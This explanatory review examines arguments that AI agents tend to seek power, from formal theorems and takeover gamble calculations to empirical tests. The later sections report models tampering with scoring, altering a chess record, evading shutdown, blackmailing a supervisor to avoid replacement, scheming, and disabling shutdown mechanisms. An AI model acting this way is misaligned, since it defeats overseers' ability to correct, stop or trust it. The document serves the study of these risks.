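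*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It requires only that the agent's decision-making be *retargetable*, meaning roughly that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to others. If *n* different swaps of the settings would each redirect the agent away from shutdown, then at least *n* times as many settings lead it to avoid shutdown as to choose it. With four end states, *n* is three, so again at most one setting in four leads the agent to choose shutdown.

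This extension covers many more agents, perhaps too many. The theorem also applies to an agent with no goal that picks one of the four end states at random. That agent avoids shutdown three times in four, but not because it is trying to survive.

### Do shuffled goals predict real behaviour?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks these results predict very little. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* he describes an agent that can shut itself down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. It values shutdown at 3, each of the two places in the left room at 2, each of the two places in the right room at 1, and everything else at 0, so it shuts itself down. If someone swapped the 3 with one of the 1s, it would go right, and most other swaps that move the 3 would also keep it running. But the swapped values belong to other, imaginary agents, and this agent acts on the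 values it has.

The count would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with the swapped values. Thorstad doubts this for an intelligent agent that has learned its values in a reasonable, if imperfect, training environment. He imagines he can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder as options raises the share of ways to rearrange his values that favour a crime from a half to three quarters, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

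His other example is an objection to how the theorem counts states. He replaces the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has 97 states and the rest of the world offers three places to settle. If the rewards are shuffled at random, the best of the 100 lies in Dreamland 97% of the time, so most agents should want to go there.

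If agents would choose Dreamland, designers have an easy remedy: give the machine one. If they wouldn't, because a clever agent would see that one dream is much like another, then the number of states on each side doesn't predict what an agent will do. That also casts doubt on the original argument about shutdown, which relies on the same kind of count.

The best reply to Dreamland stops relying on counting alone and assumes that the machine's goals concern the outside world, as companies mostly want. Every state in Dreamland leaves that world the same, so a machine whose goal is to deliver parcels has no more use for 97 dreams than for one, but it does benefit from staying on. This rescues the conclusion for such goals. However, the theorem was supposed to hold without assumptions about the machine's goals, and Omohundro's informal argument had already provided most of the support for the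 conclusion in these cases.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) partly answers the point about imaginary agents by counting only the goals that fit an agent's training. Often more than one goal fits. In the video game CoinRun, an agent was trained on levels where the coin always lay at the end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit its training equally well. When the coin lay elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

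Krakovna and Kramar then consider a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can never return to any state it met in training. Training did not constrain how the agent values the new states, so shuffling those values among the states gives other goals that are also consistent with its training. If the agent is patient enough and there are *n* new states to which it could keep returning, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of these goals lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

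The proof assumes that the agent has learned a goal, that no state has a negative reward (an agent for which every new state had a negative reward might prefer to shut down), and that training selects at random among the goals consistent with it. Thorstad would reject the last assumption, with some reason. A person who learned to be kind in one town rarely starts robbing people after moving to another. Training surely favours some ways of extending a goal to new situations over others, but the proof doesn't establish which. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions themselves and ask for research on how likely they are to hold.

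### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow concedes much to those who worry about superintelligence but finds little support for their conclusion. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what rationality alone would make Sia likely to do. Each *world*, meaning a way that everything could turn out, gets a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. The draw favours no world in advance, and learning how much Sia likes one world reveals nothing about how much it likes the others. Worlds include the choice itself, so Sia can care about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. For instance, it might dislike interrupting its calculation of pi to take humanity apart for materials.

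In a one-off decision between two actions, for example seizing a power station or leaving it alone, such desires are equally likely to favour either. Gallow finds three biases in more complicated decisions.

*Leaving less to chance.* When Sia has three or more actions to choose from, it is somewhat more likely to pick one with predictable results. Gallow measures an action's predictability by squaring the probability of each world it could lead to, adding the squares and taking the square root. An action whose result is certain scores 1, and one that could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability scores 0.5. Averaging over many worlds pulls an action's expected value towards the middle, and an action in the middle is seldom the best. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration, Sia chooses the three actions with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that,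 with three actions, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen.

Suppose Sia can keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make it choose *a*. Sia keeps its desires in two of the three possible worlds, so if each world is equally likely to be its favourite, the probability that it keeps them is two-thirds. Gallow expects the same reasoning to apply to many other decisions, so this is the one item on Bostrom's list that he supports. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

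Sia tends to favour actions that leave it more choices later. Each day it can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are five prizes and each is equally likely to be its favourite, Sia waits on the first day four times in five. Shutdown was best in only one case in four for the same reason, so Gallow and Turner agree on the core of the theorem.

They disagree about what it implies. Gallow points out that a bias towards more choices isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six risk of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing can lead to many more choices, so random desires favour playing. It also isn't obvious that killing everyone would leave Sia with more choices, because other agents constantly force decisions on it. The bias towards predictable actions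 doesn't clearly favour human extinction either, since a plan to kill everyone might depend on how people responded. Enhancing its own mind could also make Sia's future less predictable.

A bias can also make one choice more likely than another while leaving both unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either. Gallow concludes that the three biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

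Gallow's argument succeeds against anyone who thinks that rationality alone, with no information about goals, makes a machine dangerous. But no company would sell Sia, because a system that cared as much about unrelated activities as about its results would be useless. The systems people pay for are supposed to care about results, which could give them much stronger reasons to gather resources than Sia has, or training might give them equally strong reasons not to. Gallow sets aside the possibility that a machine trained for a task would simply want to do that task, and he calls for empirical work on what AI systems are likely to desire. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) similarly argues that such critiques don't remove the safety concern but change what its supporters need to show with evidence.

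### When more power is better

The philosopher Christian Tarsney recovers more of the original claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly in reply to Gallow and Thorstad. He uses decision trees, which branch wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs, and end in final outcomes. Each plan the agent could follow gives it a *lottery*, a probability for every outcome. The agent has more power in a situation where it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

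Tarsney models an agent that maximises expected utility and has a randomly generated utility function over outcomes. "Randomly generated" means that every way of assigning a given set of utilities to the outcomes is equally likely, that no region of possible utility functions is ruled out, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. He then compares four definitions of "more power".

| Situation A gives more power than situation B if | A random agent choosing between A and B |
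|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | is more likely to choose A |
| A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | chooses A with probability 1 |
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too, once someone relabels the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose A, but not always more likely |
| A extends B's range in every direction, once someone relabels the outcomes | is more likely to choose A |

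The second row has a short proof. Starting from the best lottery available in B, an agent in A can move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, which is always an improvement. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power come close to this case, because they help with nearly anything. Survival fits the first row, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a living agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information also fits the first row, because it never takes a lottery away from an agent that can ignore what it learns.

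Gallow objects that some definitions of power make it useful almost by definition, and that saying power is useful is then as uninteresting as saying free birthday candles are. Tarsney concedes that the first two proofs are elementary, but they have a less trivial consequence. An agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain power in the sense of the second row.

Real options are rarely so easy to compare, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no definition of power could rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof compares two kinds of influence. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can triple the odds of any one outcome, giving that outcome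 a 25% chance and each of the others about 8%.

An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other nine equally prefers the first situation, because there it can be certain of avoiding the bad outcome. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of success is 25% rather than 11%. Neither situation gives both agents more power, so predicting which situation an unknown agent would choose requires some knowledge of its goals.

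The exception is *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind can do better than that, whatever it wants, and near-absolute power is almost as good. How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on how well it expects to do otherwise. Suppose a failed attempt has a utility of 0 and absolute power has a utility of 1. An agent that expects 0.3 without trying should make the attempt when its chance of success is above 30%, while one that expects 0.95 should wait until its chance is above 95%.

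This ties the first step of the argument to the fourth. If a superintelligence could overpower everyone else, we could predict a good deal about what it would want while knowing almost nothing about its goals. If it had many rivals of similar strength, as the most powerful people do now, we could predict much less this way, because seeking power would be risky and might mean giving up other things it valued.

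Tarsney also leaves open whether more power for a machine means less for people. He gives the example of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. One agent's power comes at least partly at the expense of others' when agents want different things and refuse to give way, which is what people who fear misaligned AI expect.

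### From wanting power to taking all of it

Bostrom's thesis moves from what would help an agent to what agents will probably do. Thorstad separates this into two claims and adds a third, which he thinks the case for catastrophe needs:

1. *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
2. *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
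3. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, criticizes even the first claim, arguing that it needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal and that leading accounts don't yield a dangerous form of convergence. Most of the dispute, however, is about whether the first claim supports the second and whether the second supports the third.

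The first move can fail because pursuing something can mean giving up something you value more. Gallow thinks being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. The other move is harder still. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want a salary, but few rob banks and almost nobody tries to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it gives at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

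Thorstad's remaining objection is that the theorem supports the wrong premise. Turner and colleagues give reasons to expect an agent to avoid shutdown. That is an important reply to people who say they would simply switch off an agent that was trying to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that an agent would try. Turner defines power as the ability to achieve goals, so even a machine that wanted to save the whales would seek power in this sense.

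This criticism is correct about what the theorem proves, but it understates the importance of shutdown. A company that discovers a minor flaw in an agent's goals needs to be able to turn the agent off and retrain it. An agent that resisted would make the flaw permanent. It might then have a reason to weaken the people trying to correct it, even if it had no earlier intention of harming humanity. How far it would go depends on what else it values, which the theorem does not specify.

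The bank robbery comparison has a similar gap. Thorstad's values keep him from robbing the bank, and a machine might lack those values. The comparison is reassuring only if training gives machines comparable scruples that hold even when the prize is near-absolute power. Thorstad replies that people who predict catastrophe have to show that machines would care so little about the consequences, and that none of the arguments he examines shows this.

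Part of the disagreement is about how much proof is needed to justify worry. Thorstad wants a strong argument that catastrophic power-seeking is likely, because governments and donors are acting on the claim. Tarsney observes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would show power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough reason to worry. No theorem so far gives a realistic probability, because that would require knowing how often training produces each kind of goal.

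## How much of the world a goal would call for

A machine's goal can require some resources without requiring all of them. Someone mending a roof needs timber, but not the whole forest. A drive for resources would lead to the displacement of humanity only if more resources always served the machine's goal better and the machine gained more by taking them than it lost. In 2016, Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model that shows when both conditions hold for an agent indifferent to people.

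### An agent with no interest in the human region

The model divides the universe into separate regions, and humans live in one of them. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions use up resources, such as energy, matter or technology, and others produce them. The agent keeps these resources in a shared pool and can spend them in any region. It gives each region's final state a number and follows the plan with the highest total. The human region gets the same number whatever happens there, so the agent has no reason to act in that region except to gain or save resources for use elsewhere.

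An agent can gain by using up a region it doesn't care about, as a small example shows. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, destroying it to get one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to flip a bit. Suppose the agent cares only about its own region, which reads 0000, and the human region reads 1010. If the agent uses only its own region, it has to burn two of its bits to flip the other two, and it ends with two 1s. If it burns the four human bits instead, it can flip all of its own and end with four.

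The general theorem has the same structure. Let *u* be the best result the agent can get elsewhere without resources from the human region. Suppose it can extract resources there by a method that yields at least as much as it uses, as a solar panel can generate the energy that went into making it. If those resources allow any result better than *u*, every optimal plan interferes with the human region. Even if the agent cares about the region's condition, so that this can change its total by at most Δ, it still interferes whenever the extra resources allow a result better than *u* + Δ. In the example, the gain is two, so any Δ below two is too small to prevent interference.

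An agent that also cares about the human region, but wants 1s there, will flip the 0s or burn them for energy, so people who wanted the region to stay 1010 lose out in both cases.

Several assumptions do most of the work:

- Extra resources improve the result elsewhere. If the agent's own region already read 1111, burning the human bits would gain it nothing. It would have no reason to burn them, though no reason to spare them either.
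- Nobody fights back. The human region responds to each action in a fixed way that the agent knows in advance, so taking its resources carries no risk.
- Only the final state counts, so the agent loses nothing by taking longer.
- The agent finds the best plan, however hard the calculation.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that such an agent would trade with people as long as trade gained it more than force would. They reject the argument, which they attribute to the physicist Frank Tipler, that resources are so abundant that a powerful machine would leave humanity alone. A machine that can collect more energy in space can still collect Earth's. A square metre of land receives about 10<sup>7</sup> joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds on average about another 10<sup>8</sup> joules, or roughly ten days' sunlight. Anyone arguing that the machine would leave this energy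 alone has to show that taking it would use more resources than it yields. That requirement is correct in a model that doesn't count time as a resource. A real machine with a limited number of robots would presumably send them first to wherever they collected most, which might delay the stripping of Earth but would not prevent it.

### Two agents and the same gamble

Once people can resist, taking their resources is risky, and whether the risk is worthwhile depends on the agent's goal. Suppose an agent has a limited task and a 99% chance of completing it if it stays peaceful. Controlling the whole world would raise that chance to 99.9%, but a takeover attempt would succeed only 95% of the time, and failure would ruin the task. If the agent attempts a takeover, its chance of completing the task is 0.95 × 0.999, or about 94.9%, so it should stay peaceful. It should attempt a takeover only if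 success is more than about 99.1% likely.

Suppose an agent values resources in proportion to their amount and controls a millionth of the world's. The same attempt gives it an expected 95% of the world's resources, 950,000 times what it has. It should try even if the chance of success is only one in 100,000, because its expected share would still be ten times its present one.

The first result depends on how bad failure is. If a failed attempt still left an 82% chance of completing the task, the limited agent should gamble too. It should also gamble if it were unlikely to succeed peacefully, for instance because its developers were about to shut it down. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued more generally that aggression depends on how an agent values cooperation compared with both successful and failed aggression. An AI that might defeat humanity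 but can't be confident of it therefore has less reason to try than one that can.

Goals with *diminishing returns*, where each extra unit adds less than the one before, lie between those of these two agents and differ greatly from one another. In the table, an agent has $1,000, a successful takeover would bring it resources worth 10<sup>15</sup> dollars, and a failed one would leave it with $1.

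| How the agent values its resources | Chance of success needed to justify an attempt |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | About one in a trillion |
| By the logarithm of the amount, so that each tenfold increase adds the same value | 20% |
| By 1 − e<sup>−0.01*w*</sup>, where *w* is dollars held, so that value can never exceed 1 | More than 99.99% |
| Only up to the $500 it needs | None is high enough, since success adds nothing |

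A logarithm flattens quickly but never stops rising, so a large enough prize can still justify a dangerous gamble. The value the third agent places on resources has a ceiling, and $1,000 brings it close to that ceiling. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend training AI systems to value resources this way. They calculate that such an agent would prefer a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe. An agent that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would not give up that 50% chance for anything less than half the universe.

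Tests with small gambles may not reveal the ceiling. If the exponent is 10,000 times smaller, the agent treats gambles of around $1,000 almost exactly as a proportional agent would, but it would still prefer a 51% chance of about $3.94 million to a 50% chance of everything.

Some goals are even easier to meet. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the example of a system that wants a grader to give its work a high score, which its developers can simply provide. If they offer the system 99% of what it wants, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that they will keep their word. At 90% confidence, that threshold is about 89%. Redwood Research also warns that if a system mostly wants high scores but has a little ambition, satisfying the first desire could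 leave the ambition as its main motive.

### Can developers choose the shape of a goal?

Tests on current language models give some indication of how AI systems weigh gambles. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between various sure amounts of tokens and a 50% chance of 20. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens, below its average payoff of 10. GPT-5.6 valued it at about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral because the sure amounts were whole numbers. Newer models appear to choose by calculating the average payoff, although Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and its answers varied more with the wording.

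Most of the leading models became more cautious as the sums grew. When Mikaelson and colleagues offered an even chance of $5 million or $15 million, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash valued it at roughly 15% below its $10 million average, and Claude Sonnet 5 at 24% below. An agent with the milder of Thornley and MacAskill's two utility functions would value it at 43% below. The models are therefore risk-averse, as the two philosophers want, but not nearly as much. The choices were also hypothetical, and the researchers caution that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own.

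Training can change these preferences. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of an agent for which money and computing power have steeply diminishing value, and trained four open models to behave as if they were always given such a description. They then changed the form of the test, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words or having the model act through a software tool. The best versions of two Qwen models still made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for versions trained directly on the original kind of question. On two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious, refusing even favourable bets close to the borderline.

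This is encouraging only for modest gambles. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that a $100,000 bet is vastly different from a real chance to rule the world. Nobody can safely test a model by offering it that chance.

### Exactly a million paperclips

Bostrom argues that even a goal with a clear end point might lead a superintelligence to keep using more resources after it appears to have succeeded. Suppose its only goal is to make exactly a million paperclips, and it has apparently made them. It can't be completely sure, because it might have miscounted or its memory might be false. Counting again would make success slightly more probable, as would better sensors and more computers. Each check adds less than the last, but the machine has no other use for its resources, so it keeps checking and building. *Superintelligence 12*, an online guide to a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, gives the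 same argument for a goal of only ten paperclips.

The same reasoning applies to a goal confined to one place. A machine whose goal concerned only its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to make better plans for the planet and to defend it. The economist James Miller gives an extreme example in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (2023), where a machine told to keep a cup on a table for a week rearranges the solar system to reduce the risk of failure from one in a billion to one in a trillion.

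These arguments are valid for a strict maximiser that loses nothing by expanding, but risk changes the result. If the chance of a miscount is already one in a billion, removing that chance is worth only a billionth as much as the goal itself. The machine should therefore reject any plan to remove it that has more than about a one-in-a-billion chance of losing the paperclips, and a war with humanity would surely be riskier than that. This makes the desire for certainty a poor reason to start a fight. The desire matters much more in a machine that nobody can resist, because that machine loses almost nothing by expanding further and finishing its task gives it no reason to stop.

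Designers have suggested several ways to make a machine stop.

*Good-enough thresholds.* In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon proposed agents that *satisfice*, accepting any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. With a threshold of 99%, the peaceful plan in the earlier gamble would pass. But if a takeover were certain to succeed, it would pass too, at 99.9%, and the rule gives no reason to prefer the peaceful plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that a satisficing agent could also reach its threshold very effectively by building a second, powerful machine that does maximise.

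Designers could penalise side effects by subtracting value for every change the machine makes to the world beyond its task. Even a small penalty would outweigh the billionth gained by counting again, so the machine would stop. But it is hard to decide which changes to penalise. A cure for cancer would alter hospitals, pensions and populations, so a machine with a broad penalty might withhold the cure or try to cancel its effects, while a narrow penalty could miss important harms.

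Having several aims would not by itself stop a machine from taking more of the world. One reason people don't count their paperclips forever is that they have other things to do, and a machine with several aims would also lose something by spending everything on one of them. But if more resources would help with every aim, having several only changes how the machine divides the world among them. It would hold back only if expansion would damage at least one of its values, such as respect for what belongs to people.

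### Deadlines and impatience

A time limit can remove a machine's reason to keep acting after it has met its goal, which a limit on quantity does not. Gallow gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would delay the milk, so the machine goes straight to the shop. After delivering the milk, it could still spend centuries verifying the delivery. The goal "deliver the milk within ten minutes" removes the motive to keep checking, because nothing the machine does after the ten minutes can affect whether it succeeded.

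A machine with a deadline still has a reason to act before the deadline. Miller's machine could hardly rebuild the solar system in a week, but a week might be long enough to lock everyone out of the room with the cup. By contrast, a machine that must make ten million paperclips every year would be foolish to provoke people just to recount its paperclips once more, since their resistance could stop next year's production. But the need to keep producing every year also gives it a reason to resist being shut down.

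Steep discounting has a similar effect to a deadline. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), agents that give little weight to the future do not confront humans even when they face a considerable risk of shutdown, because confrontation brings losses now and gains later. Suppose a takeover is certain to succeed but requires ten years in which the agent achieves nothing else. An agent that values each year at 90% of the one before should go ahead if victory would roughly triple what it achieves each year. If it values each year at half the one before, victory would have to multiply its yearly achievement by more than 1,024.

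That is a high bar, but an agent with proportional goals and a tiny share of the world could clear it easily. If winning would bring a millionfold gain, even the second agent should fight, unless the struggle would last about 20 years or more. Bostrom adds that discounting gives a machine little reason to halt an expansion, because the cost of launching another probe in 100 million years shrinks by the same factor as the value of whatever the probe would bring back.

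### Would a superintelligence want much at all?

Some researchers doubt that high intelligence brings great ambition. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told Miller that few of the smartest scientists and engineers want to become leaders, and that AI assistants won't want to take over unless people build that desire into them. Human experience suggests that a brilliant mind can be content with a modest life.

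But scientists who avoid leadership usually have something they would rather do, such as science, and none of them has a realistic chance of controlling the world. Thornley and MacAskill suggest that people rarely attempt it largely because of diminishing returns. A machine might have neither competing interests nor diminishing returns, and it could also seek control purely as a means. A very intelligent machine can have modest goals, but LeCun's observation doesn't show that companies will build only machines like that. For example, a company might tell an agent to increase profits, which is a goal with no natural end.

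Even if most superintelligences had goals that required few resources, one whose goals called for ever more might be enough to displace humanity. Suppose developers create 20 systems, each with an independent 5% chance of having such goals. The chance that at least one does is 64%. That system would also accumulate resources faster than the others. If 1,000 systems start with equal resources, and one doubles its holdings every year by reinvesting while the others' stay constant, after ten years it has more than all the others combined.

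Both calculations need qualifying. Copies of one model would probably share its goals, so 20 systems from two training runs are closer to two independent draws than to 20. The growth calculation assumes that the other 999 machines do nothing while a rival doubles ten times, but even machines with modest goals have reason to protect what they have. Miller quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the former Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, who expects that many agents of comparable power will exist and be able to coordinate against a dangerous one, unless one system suddenly leaps ahead. If he is right, a single expansive machine would be dangerous only if it could hide its growth or outpace the others before they responded.

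## Evidence on the goals of actual AI systems

Whether real machines would have goals that require ever more resources depends on how developers make them. A programmer can specify a chess program's goal exactly, but nobody writes down a language model's goals. Developers train the model, partly by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training targets the model's behaviour, and any goals the model acquires are a by-product.

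### How training can instil the wrong goal

Experiments with very simple agents revealed two ways for this to go wrong. One is *reward misspecification*, in which the score measures something slightly different from what the developers want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* recounts a 2017 example in which researchers rewarded an agent for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head. It then saw no dry tomatoes, so it stopped watering them.

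In *goal misgeneralisation*, the score rewards the intended goal, but the agent learns a different goal that earns the same score during training. In 2022 researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. It needed keys to open chests, so it learned to collect keys for their own sake as well. In a new setting with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. The CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level wherever the coin was, is another example.

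Language models often learn from human judges, who make mistakes. Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* compares two rules that a model might learn from a judge: answer honestly, or give the answer the judge will believe. If the judge is wrong about two questions in 100, a model following the first rule would get 98 good marks and a model following the second would get 100, so training favours the second rule although nobody intended it. This explains why training can push a model towards deception, but not how strong the effect is or whether a model that had learned to please would also seek power.

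### Cheating for a higher score

Unlike the tomato agent, language models usually know what people want, but some cheat anyway. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes programming tasks on which OpenAI's o3 model tampered with the scoring or found the stored answer instead of solving the problem. Such cheating is usually called *reward hacking*. o3 did it in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. On another set, where it could see exactly how the scoring worked, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one of those tasks o3 cheated in every run.

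After one such plan, METR asked o3 whether the plan matched what the user intended, and it answered no all ten times. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. It cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, though it may have detected that the scenario was contrived. People who took METR's tests had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

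An experiment in early 2025 resembled Omohundro's example of a chess machine that would use means outside the game to win. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had seven models play against a chess program far stronger than any of them. TIME reported that OpenAI's o1-preview, in a losing position, wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly", and altered the record of the game in its own favour. Some slightly older models tried such tricks only when researchers prompted them to. Although o1-preview cheated, it was pursuing the goal given in its prompt and didn't try to gain anything beyond the win.

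Several organisations now measure how often AI models cheat. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave five models cybersecurity exercises with clear rules, and The Decoder reported the cheating rates from 475 runs per model. The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench tests for a variety of shortcuts, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 (Gray Swan, 2026). The company also tests models privately for AI companies, but it pays for the tracker's public tests itself. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the tracker's cheating rates across 25 scenarios.

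| Test (2026) | Lowest rate of cheating | Highest rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| British cybersecurity exercises | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| CheatBench | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 78% (Grok) |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

No single figure describes a model's honesty. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 11% of cases on CheatBench but only 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. Comparing models on the same test is more informative. Rates range from under 1% to over 60%, although companies train all the models by broadly similar methods. This suggests that a developer's choices matter a great deal and that training does not inevitably produce frequent cheating.

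TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn to cheat during training, because they are rewarded for passing checks and can pass some of them without doing the work. If so, cheating is a habit learned in training, with no hidden ambition behind it. Some of it may also be misunderstanding. When UK AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and often seemed to think a forbidden shortcut was allowed. But o3's ten answers of "no" show that misunderstanding can't explain every case.

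### When someone tries to switch a model off

Palisade also ran the best-known test of whether models let people shut them down. It reported its first results in 2025, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a study of 13 models. Each model worked through a list of maths problems until a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, evaded the shutdown and answered further problems in 88–95% of runs.

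Instructions strongly affected how often the models resisted shutdown. When the prompt told them to comply, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced its resistance rate to 2%.

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused because they had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. Once the researchers clarified this and explained how to comply, three leading models stopped resisting altogether. They complied even when told that a more capable system would replace them and that they would be wiped, which is when a drive to survive should have been strongest. When the shutdown order came only after they had finished the maths, they complied every time.

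So the models were apparently trying to finish their work, and had no separate goal of surviving. This matches Omohundro's prediction that a system would try to stay on as a means to some other goal. But if a goal comes from the prompt, another sentence in the prompt can override it. A goal instilled by training would persist from one task to the next, and an instruction might not be enough to override it. Palisade's test provides little evidence that current models have lasting goals that conflict with shutdown.

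*SchemeArena* (2026) tested the role of an assigned goal more directly. It measured *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that people would not want, in four older models with simulated tools. The models schemed in 22–32% of cases when the prompt contained no long-term goal, pressure or instruction to scheme. Adding an explicit long-term goal raised the rate to 74–81%. The assigned goal therefore accounted for most of the scheming, but the rate without one was still substantial.

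The most widely reported case is harder to interpret. In 2025 Anthropic gave its Claude 4 model access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic reported that most of the models it tested in such scenarios resorted to blackmail even when they had no explicit goal and the only threat was replacement. That result is better evidence than Palisade's maths problems that a model has a drive of its own, because there was no unfinished task to explain the behaviour.

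Later work weakened that interpretation. According to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that blackmail and similar behaviour in such tests came largely from prompts that stressed how important the goal was. Without that language, the risk fell to almost nothing. The plot may also have prompted the behaviour, because a secret affair, a deadline and a single compromising email are typical of thrillers, and a model trained on human writing has learned how such stories usually continue. Imitation could still do real harm, since an agent that imitates a blackmailer and has access to a company's email can send someone a real threat.

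*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers reported remarkable feats, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted many of the signs. Some AI tests openly prompt the behaviour they are meant to detect. In one, researchers told a model to achieve its goal in the long term because "nothing else matters", and counted its harmful pursuit of that goal as scheming. Summerfield and colleagues take the danger of scheming seriously and want better controls, such as comparing the same scenario with and without the suspect wording.

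A study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found some of the highest rates of interference with shutdown, even though it avoided language that stressed the goal. It gave seven models routine work at a fictional AI company, such as grading another model or managing its files. Doing the work properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the other model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had previously worked well together. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another model was present, but in only 1% when it was alone.

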